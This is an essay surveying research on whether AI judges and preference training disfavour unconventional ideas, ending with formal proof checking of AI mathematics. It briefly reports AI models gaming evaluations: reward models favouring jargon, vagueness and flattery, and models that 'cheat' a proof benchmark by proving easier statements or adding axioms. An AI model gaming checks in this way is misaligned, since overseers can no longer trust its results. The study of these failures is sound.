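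The training data is part of the explanation. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of two answers used jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time. This slight imbalance may exist only because expert answers often contain jargon, but a reward model can still learn to treat jargon as a sign of quality, even in answers where it isn't one. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with human preference in the rewritten pairs (−0.12), but positively with the reward model's preference (+0.36).

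These are faults of style, and Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test unconventional claims, but two of the faults probably affect how such claims are judged. An idea that contradicts accepted opinion is worth examining only if it is specific enough to test, such as the claim that a drug blocks a particular enzyme. A judge that prefers several vague statements to one specific statement will give such an answer a lower score. A judge that favors jargon will give a worthless theory a higher score if it is written in impressive technical language. The first fault lowers h, defined in the first section as the share of good unconventional work that a judge accepts, and the second raises f, the share of bad unconventional work that it accepts.

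Developers can correct some of this. Bharadwaj and colleagues created new training pairs in which the worse answer also had the unwanted feature, and trained the reward models further on them. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with no noticeable loss on a standard test of reward models. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points on vagueness and 17.1 on jargon. On flattery, however, it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models already favored flattery less than people did and the new training widened the gap. The method also requires developers to know which feature to remove. They can ask a model to add bullet points to an answer, but it is much harder to make an answer less conventional without changing its merit.

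### Does fine-tuning always narrow a model?

Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Much of the loss of variety can happen in this earlier stage. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems written by Tulu 3 at successive stages of training, using intermediate versions released by its developers. The base model scored 45.4% out of a possible 100%. The score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training. Each stage roughly halved the score, so typicality bias in preference data can't be the whole explanation.

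How a model loses variety in its answers depends on the training data as well as the training method. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) studied 13 versions of the Olmo 3 model across 15 tasks. Two lines of the model went through the same sequence of training methods on different data, and they lost variety in different ways. The paper also found that the loss came from the models' weights rather than from writing out reasoning before answering.

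Supervised fine-tuning can restore variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures how often two independent answers to the same question match, and divides the rate for a model by the rate for people. A ratio of 1 means that the model's answers are as varied as people's, and a higher ratio means that they are less varied. For example, if people split 60/40 between two answers, two people's answers match 52% of the time. If a model gives the majority answer 98% of the time, two of its answers match about 96% of the time, so the ratio is about 1.85.

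The team fine-tuned four small instruction-trained models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the models began with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on every survey. The fourth model had started close to the human level but became much less varied at first, reaching a ratio of 2.22 on one survey before it recovered, so fine-tuning on a small amount of data can reduce variety. On programming problems, two of the models were initially more varied than human programmers, and fine-tuning reduced their variety towards the human level.

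These results show that further training doesn't always narrow a model, but they don't refute the account of preference training above, and Skobelev and colleagues say so explicitly. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to match the distribution of the example answers, so the model gets closer to human variety as examples accumulate. Preference training pushes it toward a distribution that is already narrower than human opinion, so more comparisons only bring it closer to that narrow distribution.

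### Getting variety back

Changing the prompt can also recover much of the lost variety. With Zhang and colleagues' method, Verbalized Sampling, a user might ask for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, rather than for one joke. They reason that a request for one joke produces the most typical joke, while a request for a distribution produces something like the range of jokes in the base model.

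In tests on poems, stories and jokes, asking a model for several responses with their probabilities increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over ordinary prompting. With the fully preference-trained version of Tulu 3, this method kept about 67% of the base model's variety, compared with 24% for ordinary prompting. Human raters scored pairs of jokes on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), giving them 1.83 under ordinary prompting and 3.01 under the new method. Most of that gain came from asking for several jokes at once, since a request for five jokes without probabilities scored 2.93. The probabilities mattered more for poems, which scored 1.90 with ordinary prompting, 2.07 with a plain list and 2.39 with the full method.

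With Verbalized Sampling, models covered more of the valid answers to 40 questions that have many, such as naming a US state, and nearly all their answers were still correct. The team also had models write 1,000 competition mathematics problems under each prompting method and trained smaller models on the results. The smaller models averaged 37.5% accuracy on three mathematics tests when trained on problems from the best variant of Verbalized Sampling, compared with 30.6% for ordinary prompting.

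Preference training makes unconventional answers rare but doesn't erase them, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a model to propose new ideas. The probabilities a model writes beside its answers don't show which of those ideas are better, because they estimate how common each answer is. When Claude 4 Sonnet gave a probability for each US state it listed, the probabilities closely matched how often the states appear in a large collection of web text.

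Suppose a model gives five explanations for an experimental result, with probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5%. The textbook explanation comes first and is wrong. One of the two explanations at 5% is right, and the other rests on an algebraic mistake. A user who picks the most probable explanation gets the consensus answer, and choosing at random between the last two gives the right one half the time. Asking for more explanations makes it more likely that the list includes the right one, but it also adds wrong ones, and the probabilities don't show which are which. In their creative writing experiments, Zhang and colleagues used another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to check that quality had held up. That may be adequate for stories and poems, but using the same check for unconventional ideas assumes that a language model can already judge them on their merits.

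How a model writes may also be a poor guide to how it judges. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* reports that training after the base-model stage makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely changes how much it favours predictable writing when it judges. If that holds generally, a language model with monotonous output could still be a fairly open-minded judge. The result could also mean that the base model already favoured predictable text and later training had little to add.

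## Do current AI judges mark down unconventional work?

An AI judge can fail to notice that an unconventional idea is new, or it can notice and mark the idea down for it. It can also give new ideas fair marks on average without being able to tell the good ones from the bad. Suppose a judge correctly labels 100 papers as highly novel and gives each of them 6 out of 10. It has recognised novelty and hasn't penalised it, but its scores don't help anyone choose among the papers. Most studies of AI judges test whether they recognise novelty or penalise it, so they provide little evidence about whether a judge can pick out the good novel ideas.

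### Recognising a new idea

*Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) introduces RINoBench, a benchmark built from papers submitted in 2022 and 2023 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. ICLR reviewers had scored each paper's technical and empirical novelty. Schopf and Färber dropped every paper whose novelty scores differed by more than one point, averaged the scores for the rest, and converted them to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly innovative). They then used a language model to briefly summarize each paper's problem, aim and proposed solution. After quality checks they had 1,381 ideas, each with the titles and abstracts of about 25 related works. They asked seven models to score 277 of these ideas and explain the scores.

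Their main measure is macro-F1. For each of the five scores, F1 combines how often the model was right when it gave that score with the share of ideas deserving that score that received it. Macro-F1 is the average of these five F1 values, and a perfect judge gets 100. The best model, GPT-5, got 17.2 and the worst, Llama 3.3 70B, got 9.5. Picking one of the five scores at random for each of the 277 ideas would give about 18.5.

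The models did so badly because they avoided extreme scores and mostly answered 3 or 4. None of them gave a 1 to any of the 15 ideas that deserved one, and only two gave a 5 to any of the 34 ideas that deserved one.

The models missed the reviewers' score by about one point on average (0.93 to 1.04), which is better than random guessing (1.44) but worse than giving every idea a 3 (0.86). Middling scores keep the average error small, much as rejecting every unconventional claim kept accuracy high in the first section's example. The models also gave middling scores to the least original ideas, which overrated them, so this isn't a penalty for novelty. But a judge that scores this way would almost never single out a highly original idea.

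The models' explanations were much better than their scores. By another model's count, GPT-5 mentioned about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new. GPT-5 seems to have found the right considerations but still given a middling score.

In *Think-Probe-Respond*, Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) repeated the test with six commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and got macro-F1 scores between 15 and 17. They suspected that models encode more about an idea's novelty than their scores reveal. To test this, they used nine open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect. Each model reasoned about each idea in words, and a simple classifier predicted the reviewers' score from the model's internal state at the end of the reasoning. The model then wrote an explanation to match the predicted score.

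This raised macro-F1 to between 20.0 and 25.2, on average 22.3% above the best alternative method for each model. Six of the nine models now identified some of the least novel ideas, and all nine identified some of the most novel. Schopf and colleagues conclude that the models had formed accurate beliefs that didn't show in their final answers. That may be too strong, because the classifier was trained on ideas that reviewers had scored, so it could also have learned how often reviewers use each score. Fine-tuning the models worked less well, which suggests that learning these frequencies isn't the whole explanation. But the best result is still not far above random guessing, and the classifier learns to predict the reviewers' opinions, including their mistakes.

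### Verdicts that change with the question

A judge's verdict on novelty also depends heavily on how someone asks for it. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) selected two groups of ICLR 2026 submissions. The novel group were accepted papers rated in the top tenth of their research area, whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed. The other group were rejected papers from the bottom tenth, whose originality most reviewers had disputed and none had praised. The team also had an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, generate ideas in the same research areas, and assumed that these were less novel than the best human ones. An expert compared 30 pairs, each with one human and one generated idea, without knowing which was which, and preferred the human idea every time.

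Six models then judged pairs of ideas under several prompts that a developer might reasonably write. One prompt told the judge that reviewers at a top AI conference had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not. Another asked only which idea was novel. On pairs that contained a generated idea, GPT-5.4's accuracy was 52.6 percentage points lower with the second prompt, falling below 50% (a tie counted as an error). Its verdict changed on 55.8% of those pairs. At most one of two conflicting verdicts can be right, so the instability doesn't depend on whether the team labelled the ideas correctly.

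Every judge was more accurate on these pairs with the prompt that mentioned reviewers than with the standard prompt. This may be because models are better at predicting what reviewers will say than at assessing novelty themselves. But the sentence about reviewers also reveals that there is a clear difference between the two ideas, which might help by itself.

A developer who tests a judge only on human work could easily miss the problem. On pairs of human-written ideas, the same change of prompt moved GPT-5.4's judgments by about 7 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 21, so GPT-5.4 looked steadier. But developers often use such judges to compare systems that generate ideas. When Sternlicht and colleagues compared ideas from stronger and weaker models, changing the prompt flipped between a quarter and a third of the verdicts on average.

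Showing the judge related papers did not reliably help. In the main tests the judge received five abstracts, which raised accuracy for only some models, and by at most 16 points. In one case a judge correctly called an idea novel, then dismissed it as "a direct combination of existing ingredients" after reading papers that each presented half of it. Such a judge might also mark down the valproic acid paper described earlier, whose contribution was to connect two existing lines of research. In another case a judge recognised an unoriginal idea as a mixture of known parts, but reversed that judgement when the retrieved papers didn't contain the whole mixture. Two literature-searching tools that other researchers had built to assess novelty did worse than the cheapest plain prompt by 8 to 29 points.

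Some judges did well under the right conditions. When Claude Opus 4.6 judged human-written ideas one at a time as novel or not, it got a macro-F1 of 80.5. That is much higher than any score on RINoBench, but the task is easier, with only two possible answers and papers taken from the extremes. The novel and non-novel papers also differed in general quality, so a judge that could recognise a strong paper would have scored well even if it couldn't recognise novelty.

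Both benchmarks leave out papers whose reviewers clearly disagreed about their originality. This makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also removes many unconventional papers, since reviewers are likely to disagree about an idea that departs from accepted opinion. A model's score on either benchmark therefore mostly reflects how it handles papers on which reviewers agreed.

### Do judges give disruptive papers lower scores?

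To find out whether judges penalise unconventional work, researchers need a way of identifying it that doesn't rely on the reviewers' own scores. One option is the disruption index, which uses later citations to estimate whether a paper replaced the work it built on. It considers every later paper that cites the paper in question, or any of that paper's references, and calculates

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c),

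where a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only the references. Suppose there are 50 later papers, of which 30 cite only the new paper, 10 cite both and 10 cite only the references. D is then 0.4, which suggests that the new paper made its predecessors less necessary. If the numbers are 5, 25 and 20, D is −0.4, and the paper appears to have extended its predecessors' work. The index runs from −1 to 1.

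A paper that overthrows an accepted theory may have a high index, but so may one that introduces a convenient new dataset without contradicting anyone. The index is therefore only a rough guide to whether a paper departed from the consensus.

In *Pre-review to Peer review*, Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025) compared this index with human and AI reviewers' scores. They collected reviews of 28,033 papers, mostly from machine-learning conferences between 2017 and 2023, and had nine open-weight models review the full texts. They also had records of later citations for some of the papers.

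The table gives correlations between reviewers' scores and what later happened to the papers, along with two measures based on how unusual a paper's combinations of references were. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match exactly, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Measure | Human reviewers | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption index | −0.09 | Negative for all, strongest −0.21 (gpt-oss-120b) |
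| Citations after five years | 0.14 | 0.21 for gpt-oss-120b |
| Novelty of reference combinations | −0.10 | About 0.04 to 0.10 for most models |
| Conventionality of reference combinations | −0.13 | About 0.05 to 0.15 |

Models and human reviewers both tended to give lower scores to more disruptive papers, and the tendency was stronger in gpt-oss-120b than in people. Akella and colleagues warn that using such models as reviewers could further marginalize disruptive ideas. But the relationship is weak. Based on the squared correlation, the disruptiveness ranking accounts for about 4% of the variation in gpt-oss-120b's ranking of the papers and less than 1% of the variation in the human ranking.

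The last two rows are harder to interpret. Most models appear to slightly favour both novel and conventional combinations of references, while people appear to slightly disfavour both. This is possible because a paper can contain both kinds. But the underlying scores are low when a combination is unusual, so the direction of the result depends on how the team coded those scores. The evidence for a penalty therefore comes mainly from the disruption index.

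Even there, a negative correlation doesn't establish conformity, because Akella and colleagues could not hold merit fixed, and disruptive papers may have been less rigorous on average. The length of the reference list may also matter. When a paper has few references, later papers are less likely to cite one of them alongside it, which tends to raise its disruption index. If a judge gives higher scores to papers that discuss more of the literature, its scores will fall as disruption rises, even if it doesn't penalize disruptive ideas.

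A correlation also can't show whether a judge accepts the right disruptive papers. Suppose two judges read the same 100 disruptive papers, 20 good and 80 bad, and both accept half of all ordinary papers.

| | Good papers accepted (of 20) | Bad papers accepted (of 80) | Disruptive papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 6 | 24 | 30% |
| Judge B | 18 | 12 | 30% |

Both judges accept disruptive papers less often than ordinary ones, by the same margin. Judge A accepts 30% of the good papers and 30% of the bad, so it does no better than chance at telling them apart. Judge B accepts 90% of the good and 15% of the bad. A study that recorded only scores and disruption would find the same apparent penalty in both.

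Akella and colleagues come closest to testing for discernment when they ask whether reviewers can spot future "hit" papers, those that become the most cited in their field. They report how often a reviewer would score a randomly chosen top-1% paper above a randomly chosen paper outside that group. Chance would give 50%; gpt-oss-120b reached 60.0%, people 57.3% and another model, Qwen3-Next, 52.6%. None of these results is impressive, and the comparison with people is not quite fair. The team describe a test set of hits that human reviewers had recognised, hits they had missed, and ordinary papers they had overrated. This leaves out many of the reviewers' successes, because it excludes ordinary papers they had correctly rated low. The models' training data may also have included information about some of these papers' later reputations, whereas the reviewers read them as new submissions. The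 test also covers all highly cited papers, most of which may have been conventional.

### Generous judges

AI judges can mark disruptive papers down relative to others and still give very generous scores. The nine models that Akella and colleagues tested gave average scores between 7.56 and 8.98 out of 10, while human scores mostly fell between 3 and 7. The models scored close to human reviewers on papers that people had rated 7 or above, but several points higher than them on the worst papers. They also agreed poorly with people about which papers were better. In a separate test with five models that saw only titles, keywords and abstracts, the highest correlation with human scores was 0.15.

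A disruptive paper could therefore get a higher mark from one of these models than from a person and still rank lower among the papers the model scored. The higher mark helps if a conference accepts every paper above a fixed mark, though many bad papers would get in too. If the conference accepts only the top 100, the disruptive paper loses its place, because the model also gives the other papers generous marks.

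In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 papers from three machine-learning conferences. Most models scored the papers higher than human reviewers had, and Llama 3.3 70B scored them between 1.5 and 2.4 points higher, depending on the conference. But GPT-5.4 scored papers from the two ICLR conferences about half a point lower than human reviewers had. Replacing one model with another could therefore change how many unconventional papers pass a fixed mark, even if the two models are equally good at telling which ones deserve to pass.

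### Identical papers from different universities

Changing the author's institution while leaving the paper the same isolates one kind of deference more cleanly. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 252 ICLR 2025 papers, half of them accepted and half rejected. Each model reviewed each paper several times, under invented authors from eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities. All nine models favoured the highly ranked universities.

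The author's university usually made no difference to the whole-number rating. For accepted papers, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave the higher rating to the author from the stronger university in 25.2% of comparisons and to the author from the weaker one in 7.4%. The ratings were equal in the rest. One review included the sentence "The authors are from CMU [Carnegie Mellon University], so that's a good sign." The models also tended to give higher ratings when the author had 100 publications at leading venues rather than none.

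For seven of the models, the team could also see the probability the model assigned to each possible rating before choosing one. Averaging the ratings, weighted by these probabilities, reveals leanings too small to change a whole-number rating. With Ministral 8B, the stronger university had the higher rating in only 4.3% of comparisons for accepted papers, but the higher weighted average in 68.6%. Macharla Vasu and colleagues call this a hidden bias and suggest that training has masked it in the final rating. However, the second percentage counts differences as small as a hundredth of a point, so it shows that the leaning is consistent but not that it is large.

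Another audit suggests that the effect can be small. For *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 402,500 responses from GPT-4o-mini about ten papers from the journal *PNAS*. They attributed the papers to authors at Harvard, Stanford or two much less prestigious universities nearby. When the model acted as an editor, a less prestigious university lowered a paper's quality score by about 1%, and this held in the physical, biological and social sciences. When it acted as a reviewer, the score fell by about 0.6%. The share of recommendations to reject rose from 6.7% to 7.2%, but this increase was only just statistically significant.

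All ten papers were good enough for a leading journal, so few were close to rejection. Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for borderline papers. Neither audit tested whether it also matters more for papers with surprising claims, but it might, because a judge that can't check a claim has more reason to rely on the author's reputation.

Removing the author's name and university is an obvious remedy, and it is easier with a model than with a human colleague who may recognise the work. But GPT-4o-mini could identify who really wrote six of the ten *PNAS* papers, so Howell and colleagues altered the titles and abstracts until it no longer could. No similar remedy exists for conformity, because an editor can't remove a paper's disagreement with the textbooks without changing its argument.

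### Reviews that experts prefer

Despite these weaknesses, AI reviews have done well in direct comparisons with human ones. In 2026 Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University compared 134 human reviews with reviews of the same papers by Anthropic's Claude Opus, Times Higher Education reports. The human reviews came from their institute's rapidPeer service, which pays scholars to comment on drafts before journal submission. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 picked the AI review in every pair. Three former editors of leading journals looked at ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time (26 of 30 verdicts, if each editor judged all ten). King said he had expected to find a good justification for human reviewing.

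King and Worthington warn that AI reviews might make science more uniform by pushing papers towards "homogenous arguments and conclusions". They cite research in which AI tended to favour conventional and majority ideas. Their experiment couldn't detect this effect. A language model and people who had edited leading journals decided which review was better, and both used the criteria that rapidPeer already applied. If a review raised all the standard objections to an unorthodox paper, and those objections were mistaken, an experienced editor who shared the assumptions behind them might well consider the review excellent.

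The judges would have had particular difficulty noticing such a mistake because, as the political scientist Paul Musgrave points out in his newsletter, they did not see the papers. They could tell that one review was more detailed or better organised, but not whether the reviewer had misunderstood the paper. This matters especially for novel work, since Boudreau and colleagues' grant experiment suggested that experts misread unfamiliar ideas. Musgrave also objects that the study draws broad conclusions from a small sample, and that its criteria reward reviews that cover everything, whereas he thinks the best human reviewers pick out the few points that matter.

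He suggests the judges may just have favored the style of AI writing. Models tend to prefer text written by models, and King and Worthington ran no placebo test to rule this out. For example, they could have had a model rewrite the human reviews in its own style without adding new points. If the judges had preferred the rewritten versions to the originals, style would explain at least part of the result.

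Musgrave reached some of these criticisms with help from Claude Opus 5.5, which he had asked to review the study. The model's review impressed him, but he still does not think machine judgement should replace human judgement. He also says critics fear that the prompts journals write for AI reviewers would lock in whichever views dominated a discipline when AI reviewing began. Human reviewers have fixed ideas too, but they retire and younger ones replace them, while a prompt stays the same until someone changes it.

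A study of QED, an AI tool that scores the originality and validity of biology preprints (papers posted online before peer review), examined cases where the tool disagreed with an established judge. Its developers, led by the biologist Oded Rechavi, scored nearly 5,000 preprints, almost 3,000 of which had since appeared in journals. The Scientist reports that papers with higher scores tended to appear in higher-ranked journals. That correlation alone couldn't show whether QED had learned to recognise good work or only the kind of work that prestigious journals publish.

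The developers therefore made pairs of papers in which one had a high QED score but appeared in a low-ranked journal, and the other had a low score but appeared in a high-ranked one. They asked experts which paper was better and told them not to check where the papers had appeared. The experts chose the paper with the higher QED score 75% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If QED's scores were only an imperfect imitation of the journals' decisions, the experts should usually have chosen the paper from the higher-ranked journal.

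This is encouraging evidence that an AI judge can improve on a conventional measure of quality. But QED's developers ran the study, and at least one of the experts had a preprint that QED ranked in the top 1%. More importantly, the study used the experts' judgment as the standard. It shows that QED can come closer to expert opinion than journal rank does, but it doesn't show how QED would judge a sound paper that most experts reject. Papers in low-ranked journals also aren't necessarily unconventional.

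### Would a panel of AI judges be independent?

If one AI judge is unreliable, a journal or developer might average the scores of several. As with Condorcet's juries, how much this helps depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose n judges are equally accurate, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is c. Averaging their scores reduces random error as much as averaging

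n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

fully independent judges would. With nine judges and no correlation, this is nine. With a correlation of 0.2 it falls to about 3.5, and with a correlation of 0.5 to 1.8. At 0.5, even a thousand judges would be worth slightly less than two independent ones.

We can't calculate this correlation from the studies above, but they contain evidence of shared tendencies. All seven models in Schopf and Färber's original test failed to identify the least novel ideas. All nine models in Akella and colleagues' study overrated weak papers and gave disruptive ones lower scores. All nine in Macharla Vasu and colleagues' audit favoured prestigious universities. Models probably share these tendencies partly because developers train them on similar text and similar human preferences.

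The models also differ a good deal from one another. On ICLR 2025 papers, Llama 3.3 70B scored 1.81 points above human reviewers on average, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.54 below them. Sternlicht and colleagues found that the same change of prompt could make one judge more accurate and another less. A panel of different models should therefore cancel out some of the errors caused by one model's quirks or an unlucky prompt, but not a bias towards accepted opinion that all the models share.

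How often a panel's members agree can be a misleading measure of their independence. Two independent judges who are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions will agree on 82% of them and both be wrong on 1%. Two judges who are each right on only 60% can also agree on 82%, if they are both wrong on 31%. To tell these pairs apart, a developer needs questions whose answers are known from something other than the judges' opinions.

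## Can proofs, program tests and experiments replace agreement?

An external check is a test whose result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the output, such as a program run, an experiment or a proof checker. Mathematicians have mostly worked without one. For centuries they have settled what is true by consensus, as the mathematician Melissa Lee writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), and referees can take years to review a long technical paper. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, provides an external check. An author writes a proof as a series of steps from stated axioms, and a small program, the Lean kernel, checks that each step follows.

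Lean's kernel checks only the formal steps of a proof, so neither the author's reputation nor the popularity of the conclusion can affect the result. One of the two physics papers in the first section divides by a quantity that can be zero. In Lean, an author has to prove that a quantity isn't zero before cancelling it, so that paper's derivation would fail at that step, while the other paper's sound derivation would pass. Lean couldn't confirm the sound paper's assumptions about nature, which would still need an experiment.

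A proof checker without bugs accepts every valid complete formal proof of an unconventional claim and rejects every invalid one, so h is 1 and f is 0 in the first section's notation.

### Training on checked answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers use such a check in place of a reward model. In one training step, the model might write eight attempts at the same problem. A checker gives each attempt 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Suppose two pass, one by the usual route and one by a strange route. The average reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt scores 0.75 above the average and each failing attempt 0.25 below it. A common version of the method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), also divides these differences by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives about 1.73 and −0.58. Training then makes attempts with positive scores more likely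 and attempts with negative scores less likely.

The external check gives the strange proof the same score as the usual one, whereas a reward model with typicality bias would have scored it lower. No rater has to understand or like the proof, so the score doesn't depend on a judge that learned its opinions from people and would pass them on to the next model.

But the model has to produce the strange proof before the checker can reward it. If all eight attempts fail, they all score exactly the average, so the model learns nothing from them. A proof that the model writes once in 100 attempts has about a 47% chance of appearing at least once in a batch of 64. If earlier preference training has made it a hundred times rarer, the chance falls to 0.6%. The model also uses its usual route more often, so that route is reinforced more, even though the checker treats both routes alike.

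*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an early success by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which trained a base model by rewarding it for correct answers to mathematics problems and for programs that passed tests, without human preference labels. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Checking the final answer is weaker than using a proof checker, though, because faulty reasoning passes if it happens to reach the right number.

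### Searching for better programs

An external check can also guide a search without any change to the model's weights. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) starts from a program and a scoring function, both written by people. In each round, it shows a language model some earlier programs from a database, and the model proposes changes. AlphaEvolve then runs the changed program, scores the result and adds both the program and its score to the database. It keeps varied programs as well as the highest-scoring ones, because an unusual program with a middling score may be a few changes away from a very good one.

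The textbook method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers) uses 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice handles the 4×4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for such methods, and the program found one that uses 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Regardless of how the program found the method, anyone can verify it by expanding its formulas and comparing them with the definition of matrix multiplication.

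Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. For every problem, a computer could score the proposed solutions, and people had decided what the score would measure.

### Checked and unchecked results in mathematics

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, often with a guess at the answer. At the request of the research institute Epoch AI, Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website about these problems, chose the 68 most interesting and difficult ones that were still open in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that five models then tried each problem once, and could spend up to $300 and work for up to 72 hours on each. A solution had to be a Lean proof or disproof. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and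 the other four models solved none. In less systematic attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution.

One of the five was a disproof of a conjecture about sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, are the obvious example, but 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work, and their largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this in two of its four attempts. The checker accepted both disproofs, though a judge that deferred to Erdős would have marked them down.

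Epoch AI also guards against models that cheat, for example by proving an easier statement or adding a convenient axiom. A program called Comparator keeps its own copy of each problem and accepts a submission only if it proves exactly that statement from permitted axioms. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October 2026, many of them from a single release by OpenAI.

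Some of AI's mathematical successes seem to come from trying what people had neglected. In the *unit distance* problem, another Erdős problem, the task is to place points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than a suitable square grid. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* explains that an OpenAI model disproved this by building a grid in a higher dimension and projecting it onto the plane. Bloom, quoted in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, says the AI often gets its most surprising results by persevering with approaches that people may have dismissed as not worth the time. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) told Scientific American that experts and students may also spend less time on a problem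 once it has a reputation for being hard.

In these cases, the model produces the unexpected construction and the checker tests whether it is correct, except that human mathematicians checked the first unit-distance proof. A system can therefore make an unconventional discovery without being able to judge unconventional ideas, since it may generate many attempts until one passes.

OpenAI's larger release, on 6 October 2026, shows how much depends on checking the proofs. It contained 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, mostly produced by an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. OpenAI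 acknowledged that some of the others might contain errors and withdrew three manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It corrected several more whose mistakes had invalidated their results. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but he worries about the majority that have no Lean proof.

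An unreliable check is more dangerous when a model attempts many problems. Suppose a model attempts 4,000 problems, solves 300 and writes wrong proofs for the rest. If a reviewer accepts every correct proof and 5% of the wrong ones, 185 of the 485 accepted proofs, or 38%, will be wrong. A proof checker would reject all 185 of these wrong proofs.

Readers had trouble judging the manuscripts by reading them. A senior colleague of Lee's said one was so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. When Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, it described at least one high-profile result as "a serious hallucination". The writing may deserve these reactions, and some of the proofs may be wrong. But someone who rejects a manuscript because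 it is unreadable or comes from a stranger will reject sound arguments along with unsound ones. With a Lean proof, the reader can ignore the prose and check only whether the formal statement is the right one.

### Does the formal statement match the claim?

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that this is the statement people care about. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that a model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that hundreds of papers rely on. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. The hypothesis holds that in the worst case any algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. The claimed disproofs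 rely on algorithms that would beat any such bound once n is large enough.

Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker time bound than its paper, but one still strong enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis. Anthropic used AI models to compare its Lean proof with its printed proof, and other instances of the models that wrote the Lean proof reviewed it. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that by 28 November no human had confirmed either result. Copies of a model may share its mistakes. That objection applies to the comparison of the two proofs, as it does to a panel of similar AI judges, but not to the kernel's check of the Lean proof.

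Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, told AFP that he felt vindicated (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026). If the disproofs hold, his view will be a clear case of a minority opinion that turned out to be right. He and the two researchers who first proposed the hypothesis are organising an independent review, but they have warned that their participation "should not be taken as certification" (Enter.co, *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, in Spanish).

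OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, includes a Lean proof and a paper. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the paper's argument. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says the model may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem is proved, but the paper's argument still needs to be checked separately.

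Writing a formal proof can also take far more work than finding the idea. The unit-distance disproof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, while a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the Lean library didn't yet contain. Epoch AI lists this extra work among its benchmark's limitations. A rule that accepted only formal proofs would for a time have rejected the 18-page version, although it was correct. Ideas that use mathematics nobody has yet formalised take the most work to prove formally, and these may include some of the most unconventional ones.

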